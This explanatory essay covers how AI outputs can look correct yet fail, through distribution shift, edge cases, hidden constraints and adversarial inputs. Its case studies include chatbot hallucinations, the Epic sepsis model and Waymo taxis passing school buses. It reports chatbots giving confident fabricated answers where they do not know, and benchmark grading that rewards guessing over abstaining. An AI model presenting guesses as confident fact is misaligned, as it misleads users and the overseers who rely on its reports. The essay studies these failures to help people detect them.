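# When plausible AI outputs fail: distribution shift, edge cases, hidden constraints and adversarial inputs

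## Why an AI output can look right and be wrong

AI systems sometimes produce wrong answers that look correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context or said it did not know. Two of the three expansions fit the letters, and a reader unfamiliar with the abbreviation could not tell from the wording that the answers were wrong.

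A *plausible output* has the surface features of a correct one (fluency, the right format, confidence, apparent completeness), whether or not it is correct. *Routine validation* is the set of checks people normally make before accepting an output or deploying a system, such as a score on test examples, a software test suite or a quick human review. The *overseer* is the person meant to notice and correct the system's errors, and a *false acceptance* occurs when the overseer approves a wrong output. The main protection against false acceptance is *task understanding*, which means knowing enough about the task to judge an output without relying on how it looks or on the system's explanation of it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Deskilling* is a decline in a person's unaided performance after a period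 of working with automation.

### Four sources of failure

Suppose a firm uses a program to read the amount due from scanned invoices, and the developers trained and tested it on several years of the firm's own paperwork.

The firm starts buying from German suppliers, who write 1,250 as 1.250, and the program reads it as 1.25. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those its developers trained and tested it on. An *edge case* is a rare or extreme situation that the system should handle but that the training and test data hardly cover. Here it might be a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the firm and turns up once in several thousand documents.

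A *hidden constraint* is a condition that a correct output must meet but that the request does not state. The developers asked for the amount due, but nobody wrote down that the accounts department also needs the program to skip reminders for bills the firm has already paid. An *adversarial input* is one chosen to make the system fail. For example, a dishonest supplier prints a second, larger total in grey type that a clerk will overlook but a scanner will pick up. In all of these cases, the program returns a correctly formatted amount in the right field.

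These categories overlap. If credit notes become common after a change of supplier, the edge case has become a distribution shift. The grey total is unlike anything in the training data, as adversarial inputs often are, but an attacker may just as well find an ordinary-looking invoice on which the program happens to fail. Hidden constraints tend to go unnoticed because ordinary cases happen to satisfy them; as long as no supplier sent reminders, "read the total" and "read what we still owe" were the same task. The distinctions matter mostly because the fixes differ. More German invoices in the training data would help with the decimal point, but not with the unwritten rule on paid bills or a supplier who studies the program and changes the trick.

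### What a held-out test measures

A little notation makes the gap in routine validation exact. Write $x$ for an input, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the system's output on $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $P(x)$ be the frequency of $x$ in the source from which the developers drew their training and test data, and $Q(x)$ its frequency in use. The expected error under each distribution is then

$$R_P=\sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x),\qquad R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x).$$

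In a *held-out test*, the developers keep some examples out of training, run the finished system on them and count the errors. This helps detect a system that has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so the count estimates $R_P$. A larger held-out test estimates $R_P$ more precisely, but is informative about $R_Q$ only to the extent that $Q$ resembles $P$.

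Suppose the invoice program gets 1% of domestic documents and 40% of foreign ones wrong. If one document in a thousand in the archive is foreign, the error rate $R_P$ is about 1.04%, and a test on 1,000 documents will contain one foreign invoice on average. If a fifth of next year's documents are foreign, the error rate $R_Q$ will be 8.8%, even though the program and its test score are unchanged.

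Edge cases can do harm even when $Q$ equals $P$, because an average gives a rare situation almost no weight, however serious the error. A hidden constraint makes $\ell$ itself wrong. The test marks an output as right when someone who knew the whole requirement would mark it as wrong, so the estimate of $R_P$ is also too low. With an adversary, $Q$ depends on the system, because someone searches for inputs on which it fails and submits them.

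$Q$ can depend on the system even when nobody intends harm. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, observe that people see a few of a model's answers and then decide what else to use it for. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tries both, correctly uses the weaker model only for arithmetic, and concludes that the stronger one can do mathematics in general. The stronger model then makes errors in use and the weaker one makes none, even though the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does and would therefore score at least as well on any fixed test.

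### Why the form survives when the content fails

None of this explains why a wrong output looks right. A calculator displays an error message when given an impossible calculation, and one might hope that an AI system would do something similar.

Part of the reason is how classifiers work. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels by computing a score for every label and returning the label with the highest score. Usually it also converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will therefore return one of them for a photograph of a lorry. It may do so at 95%, because the percentages compare the labels with each other and do not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. Developers can add a rule that withholds the label when the scores are low or close together, but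 the rule uses the same scores, so the lorry may still be labelled as a cat or a dog.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no fixed list of labels, but they have a related problem. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nearly every sentence in that text is an example of spelling and grammar, and many show what a confident answer sounds like, but perhaps only one gives the birthday of a particular minor official. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same line of research, compares this to labelling pet photographs. An algorithm trained on millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the animals apart. If the pictures are labelled with the pets' birthdays instead, it will always make errors, however advanced it is, because nothing in a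 picture determines the date.

Kalai and colleagues turn the comparison into a bound. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate text, so one can use it to classify texts as valid or erroneous: valid if the probability is above a certain threshold, erroneous if below. Now test that classifier on a mixture, half valid texts and half errors picked at random. Their first theorem relates the share of errors in what the model generates, $\mathrm{err}$, to the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"):

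$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of possible valid texts to possible erroneous ones, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong (a birthday has 364 wrong answers). The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If nothing in the data separates the true birthday from the false ones, the classifier does badly, and the model must generate false birthdays at a corresponding rate.

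For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show in a simplified setting that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries recur constantly, so they cause few errors. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and that prompts in use follow the same distribution as prompts in training. Under distribution shift, the second assumption fails, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors to be even more frequent.

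The bound does not explain why chatbots invent references, which is among their best-known failures. People mention books and articles over and over, so the bound gives no reason to expect many errors in references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

All this concerns a model fresh from pretraining. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", and to some extent it does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the persistence of confident errors to the way people grade models, and compares the models to students facing a hard exam. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model that names a random date for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains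 has none. The same reasoning applies to any question graded this way. Abstaining always scores zero, and some answer has a probability above zero of scoring one, so abstaining never maximises the expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks that the 2026 paper reviews, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little.

The same paper gives results for two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers tested each model on the questions alone, then again with a note that only correct answers earn credit and errors carry no penalty.

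| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each error subtracts a point, the order reverses, with o4-mini at −56.2 and GPT-5-mini at −4.8. In the last row, the note raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from about a fifth to about three quarters, with no change in what the model had learned. Whether a gap in knowledge produces an admission or a confident falsehood evidently depends a good deal on what the instructions reward.

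That is evidence about a model's behaviour when it answers, and it does not establish that accuracy grading during development produced the habit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point: Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but their analysis does not separate the two empirically. The incentive account does fit the history. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The early ones often avoided the question, sometimes by producing text that didn't answer it. The larger ones that developers had tuned to follow instructions were right more often, but also gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often.

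### Why people read fluency as competence

An overseer who takes a polished answer for a competent one is relying on a cue that used to work with human authors. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how well it worked on Freelancer.com, where employers post small programming jobs and freelancers bid with a short written proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 did, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

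*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) followed the same site through April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that wrote a tailored proposal at one click. Employers noticed the change. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to work histories. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for the same kind of work, possibly because they knew the pool of applicants well enough to see that it had changed. Someone with a single answer on an unfamiliar subject has no such pool to compare it with. In an experiment with 81 participants, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found no significant difference between people's ratings of fluent fabrications (6.28 on average) and of true text (5.78) when they had no other signal to go on. The sample is small, and a null result can't show that readers are unable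 to tell the difference, but the ratings gave no sign that they preferred the true text.

People also judge whether an answer is reliable by how hesitant the speaker sounds. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human errors cluster at the edge of what a person knows, become more frequent when the person is tired or distracted, and usually come with warning signs. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People developed copy-editing, double-entry bookkeeping and surgical instrument counts to catch errors they could anticipate. In their view, language models' errors seem to occur at random, don't cluster by topic, and are stated as confidently as everything else.

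The essay acknowledges that models somewhat resemble people, since small changes in wording alter both models' answers and people's answers to opinion polls. Later evidence counts more strongly against the claim that models' errors are random. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores overall, with errors concentrated in questions involving Bayesian probability or knowledge that is still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different developers gave the same wrong answer, so checking one chatbot against another can miss such errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) put everyday causal questions to 142 people and 46 models and found similar patterns of error in both, although the most accurate models matched the human pattern less well. The claim about confidence also needs qualifying, because GPT-5-mini left 63% of the bare SimpleQA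 questions unanswered.

AI errors follow a pattern, but it is a poor guide to where an overseer can stop checking. Zhou and colleagues found that models failed more often on questions that people consider hard, but almost no level of difficulty was low enough for the failures to stop. The people who checked the outputs also often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* tested models on forming plurals of invented words. Accuracy followed the number of people who speak a language more closely than the difficulty of its grammar, so an overseer who focused on languages with difficult grammar would have checked the wrong ones.

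People quickly form expectations of a model from its answers. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 cases in which a participant saw a model's answer to one question and then judged how likely the model was to answer another correctly. For most pairs of questions, the participant's opinion did not change, but when opinions changed, they did so in consistent and predictable ways. The researchers used these judgements to estimate how well models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers from the most capable models led people to trust them with questions the models could not answer.

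## A hospital sepsis alarm used on patients unlike those it was built on

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors can often be certain only in hindsight, so a few hours' warning would be very useful. In 2018, Epic Systems released a program meant to provide that warning. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's electronic record software.

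The Epic Sepsis Model uses the demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures that staff have already entered in a patient's record. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. Epic developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

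Epic reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

### The validation at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the original model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the study's counts give the following results.

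| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the patients it caught received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) triggered an alert and did not receive antibiotics in that window. Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff had re-examined patients at every alert, they would have needed 109 examinations to find each case of sepsis occurring in the next four hours.

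Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that hospitals need to tune the model before relying on it. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

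The last point is fair, and 183 patients in under a year at one health system is not trivial. Raising the threshold would help only with false alarms. It cannot recover any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably add to them, and it would not change the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alarm that ranks patients poorly might still save lives by making staff more attentive, but an association is weak evidence that it did.

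### Covariate, label and concept shift

As in the invoice example, $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input $x$ in the developers' data and in use. Here $x$ is the content of a patient's record, and $y$ is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The Michigan patients could differ from those in Epic's data in several ways, each with different consequences for the model.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of records changes, but a given record still implies the same risk. In symbols, $Q(x)\neq P(x)$ while $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. A hospital that starts to admit more elderly patients is an example, provided that an elderly patient with a given record is as likely to develop sepsis there as anywhere else. Developers who know how much more or less common each kind of record has become can then estimate the error in use from their old test data, by giving each test case a weight of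 $Q(x)/P(x)$:

$$R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x).$$

Because two patients with the same record can have different outcomes, $\ell(x)$ is now the probability that the model is wrong on record $x$. The formula assumes that this probability is the same in both places, which holds when $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. It also requires $P(x)>0$ wherever $Q(x)>0$, because reweighting the test data can't account for a kind of patient they don't include.

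Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be very unstable. One archived invoice in a thousand was foreign, against one in five the following year, so each foreign invoice in the test gets a weight of 200. With one foreign invoice in a test of 1,000 documents, the weighted error is about 0.8% if the program happens to read that invoice correctly and about 20.8% if it misreads it. The true error was 8.8%.

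In *label shift*, the condition becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before, and so do patients who do not: $Q(y)\neq P(y)$ while $Q(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it goes off for 80% of patients with the condition, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of those without it. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition. The alarm goes off for 80 of them and for 45 of the other 900, so 64% of alarms are correct. Now move it to a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition. It goes off for 16 of them and for 49 of the others, and about 25% of alarms are correct. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$ (the share of patients who have the condition), the general formula is

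$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

Nothing about the alarm has changed between the two hospitals, but staff at the second would have good reason to trust it less.

Epic's separate model for children is an extreme case. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits, in which 189 children had sepsis, or about one in 880. The model identified 36% of the cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply a specificity of nearly 99%, so the high share of false alerts is mostly due to the rarity of sepsis, which does not explain the missed cases. At that prevalence, a model that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of the time, yet the article counts it in the model's favour that 99% of children without an alert had no sepsis.

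A difference in sepsis prevalence alone cannot explain the gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of patients with sepsis, as long as the mix of patients within each group stays the same.

Different definitions of sepsis explain part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after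 clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

This is a form of *concept shift*, in which the same record gets a different label, so $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$. It can happen because the world has changed or, as here, because the people who assign $y$ apply a different rule. Reweighting the old records does not help in either case, because their labels still follow $P(y\mid x)$.

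*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule for identifying sepsis matters. The researchers ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. They then compared the same scores with three official definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the federal definition for disease surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and 0.94 under the criteria behind hospital quality reports. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

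The model's accuracy also varies with the hospital and its patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) scored patients at four health systems with the original model and applied Sepsis-3 at all of them. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the model did as well as Epic had said it would at one of the four. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals, which the university described in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. In such a hospital, a patient without sepsis may look nearly as ill as a patient with it. Specificity therefore changes along with prevalence, whereas the prevalence example assumed it stayed constant.

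### The arrival of COVID-19

The University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses had said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured alerts there and at three other health systems. Three weeks before each system's first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after the first case, they had 6,634 patients, and 1,363 (21%) triggered an alert.

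Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. That is covariate shift, but it can explain only part of the change. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to 14% without changing the number of alerts. But the number of alerts rose by 43%, so the patients who remained, or who had newly arrived, must have had records that the model scored higher.

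Some of these alerts may have reflected concept shift. Fever, fast breathing and low blood oxygen would often have pointed to a bacterial infection in 2014, but in April 2020 they could come from a virus that antibiotics do not treat. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so their counts cannot distinguish concept shift from a simple rise in the number of very sick people. They note that even accurate alerts would have been a problem, since many hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. Monitoring can detect a doubling of alerts within days, but someone has to establish which patients had sepsis to find out whether the extra alerts are wrong.

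### Signs that doctors already suspected sepsis

A *shortcut feature* is an input that predicts the right answer in the training and test data for a reason that does not hold, or does not help, when the model is used. For example, doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, and often start antibiotics. Both go into the patient's record, and a model that gives weight to them will be very good at ranking patients with sepsis above those without it, but its ranking will reflect what the doctors already suspect.

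The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test for this. The researchers computed the AUC three times from the scores the original model had given 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62, close to the 0.63 of the 2021 study, when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, hardly better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

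Part of that fall would occur with any model, because sepsis is harder to recognise before its signs have developed. But the original model used antibiotics as a predictor, and other results fit the same explanation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases within six hours, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

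The revised model does much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The result was less clear at Mass General Brigham. Excluding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The revised model may therefore still pick up some of the doctors' suspicion. However, a measure of how many high scores are correct also rose, which suggests that the restriction had changed the mix of patients as well.

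The sepsis shortcut does harm even when the model stays at the same hospital. In most examples of shortcut learning, the feature stops working when the model moves. A new hospital might take blood cultures from everyone with a fever, for example, so an order would no longer predict sepsis well. At Michigan, a blood culture order predicted sepsis as well as before, but the prediction came too late to help. The evaluation covered every hour of a patient's stay (in effect, $P$), but a warning is useful only in the small part of the stay before anyone suspects sepsis ($Q$).

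### Models with the same score

The model without the shortcut will not necessarily score better on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

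Suppose there are two sepsis models. One relies on blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory values, and the other on whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. The developers test both on 1,000 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, where doctors order cultures selectively. Each model flags 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 45 of the 900 without. The hospital then starts taking a culture from every patient with a fever, which means all 100 patients with sepsis and 300 of the others. The first model's alerts don't change, but the second now flags all 400 patients with a fever, and the share of its alerts that are correct falls from 64% to 25%.

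Before the change in policy, the held-out test could rule out a model that failed on familiar patients, but it gave no reason to prefer either of these two models, and would have given none even with 100,000 patients. Which model the developers end up with may depend on details they never considered, such as the random numbers used to start training. To choose between the models, they need cases in which patients had a culture ordered but no sepsis, or sepsis but no culture ordered, or else knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that a doctor's order is not a symptom.

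### The revised model and local tuning

Epic has argued since 2021 that if a model does badly because a hospital's patients are different, the hospital can adjust it. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside evaluations published up to August 2025 and found a mean AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, below the range the company had reported. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those evaluations concerned its first-generation models and that the current one has local adjustment built in. The reply is accurate but incomplete, because more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. The revised model was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals.

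For pure label shift, the adjustment is simple. If a score corresponds to a certain risk at the old prevalence, its meaning at the new one follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{Q(y{=}1\mid x)}{Q(y{=}0\mid x)}=\frac{P(y{=}1\mid x)}{P(y{=}0\mid x)}\times\frac{Q(y{=}1)/Q(y{=}0)}{P(y{=}1)/P(y{=}0)}.$$

In the example above, an alarm that is correct 64% of the time at a prevalence of 10% is correct 25% of the time at 2%. Recalibrating the model for the lower prevalence corrects the predicted risks, but it leaves the order of the patients unchanged and so cannot improve the AUC. To get a better ranking, the hospital has to retrain the model on its own records.

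The revised model, which Epic released in 2022, allows for that. It replaces the logistic regression with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and it defines sepsis by Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model", Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model on their own past patients. The revised model outperformed the original on every measure at every site. The table gives the results at the threshold that catches 60% of cases.

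| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The differences between the thresholds in the table are the best argument for local adjustment. A hospital that copied Emory's 37 when it needed Michigan's 14 would miss many of its cases. Prevalence also affects the share of alerts that are correct. MetroHealth has the best ranking of the four sites, but a smaller share of its alerts is correct than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. Tuning doesn't solve this problem, and even at the best site about three in four alerts are false.

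It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from tuning. The type of model, the definition of sepsis and the inputs changed at the same time, and no site in the study ran the revised model untuned. The closest comparison is a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The untuned version's AUC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned sites. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the new design, but the hospitals differ, so it does not rule out a benefit from tuning.

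Tuttle and colleagues calculated that 0.86 from one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score in the whole stay. Ward staff, however, see a series of scores and have to judge each time whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. When the researchers evaluated the scores hour by hour, with an eight-hour horizon, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over the same horizon with a version trained on local data. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may well explain some of the difference, but the patients and the calculations also differed.

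The two teams' results also support different conclusions about whether to silence repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time after the first one, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the total. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same interval, the hour-by-hour AUC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alarms, and that the silence after a false alarm blocks the alert that would have come at the right time.

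Tuning cannot help some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the revised model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. The AUC of 0.82 does not include them.

Tuning also fits the model to the period its data came from. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on patients from early 2023 and saw no decline in performance between March and August 2024, so a locally trained model can maintain its performance for more than a year when little changes. But a hospital using a model tuned on its 2019 records would have had wards full of COVID-19 patients in April 2020, and none of those records included the disease.

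## Robotaxis, stopped school buses and flooded roads

Some situations a driving system must handle are so rare that its developers have few examples of them, whereas a hospital sees sepsis every week and so can retrain a sepsis model on its own patients. The driving system's developers may learn of a fault only when someone else's camera records it.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 22 September 2025, one of them approached a school bus from a side street in Atlanta while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side, extended, so other traffic had to stop and wait. The taxi stopped, but then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away past the stop arm.

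The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

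The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 incidents by late November. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo had not done so, and Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, quotes the district's police chief, who said the company disagreed with the district's view of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

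### The fix and the violations that followed

In a software recall, the company reports a defect to NHTSA and changes the program, without bringing any cars back to a garage. Waymo filed such a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The cars were stopping for school buses, or starting to. But the software also had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

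The feature was older than the August release, but Waymo found that it had caused this behaviour only since that release. Waymo had completed 100 million miles by July, all with earlier versions of the software, so those miles were no evidence of how the new version would behave at a school bus. But the August release may not explain every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any before late August must have had another cause.

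Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported that it had passed validation, but did not describe the tests. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. Austin reported five more violations in November, after installation began. Some of those cars might still have had the old version, but the cars in later violations could not have. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a violation on 25 March.

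The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed an incident of 12 January, mostly from video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty taxi was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it. After a fourth car went past, the assistant answered "No". The taxi then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind the taxi followed.

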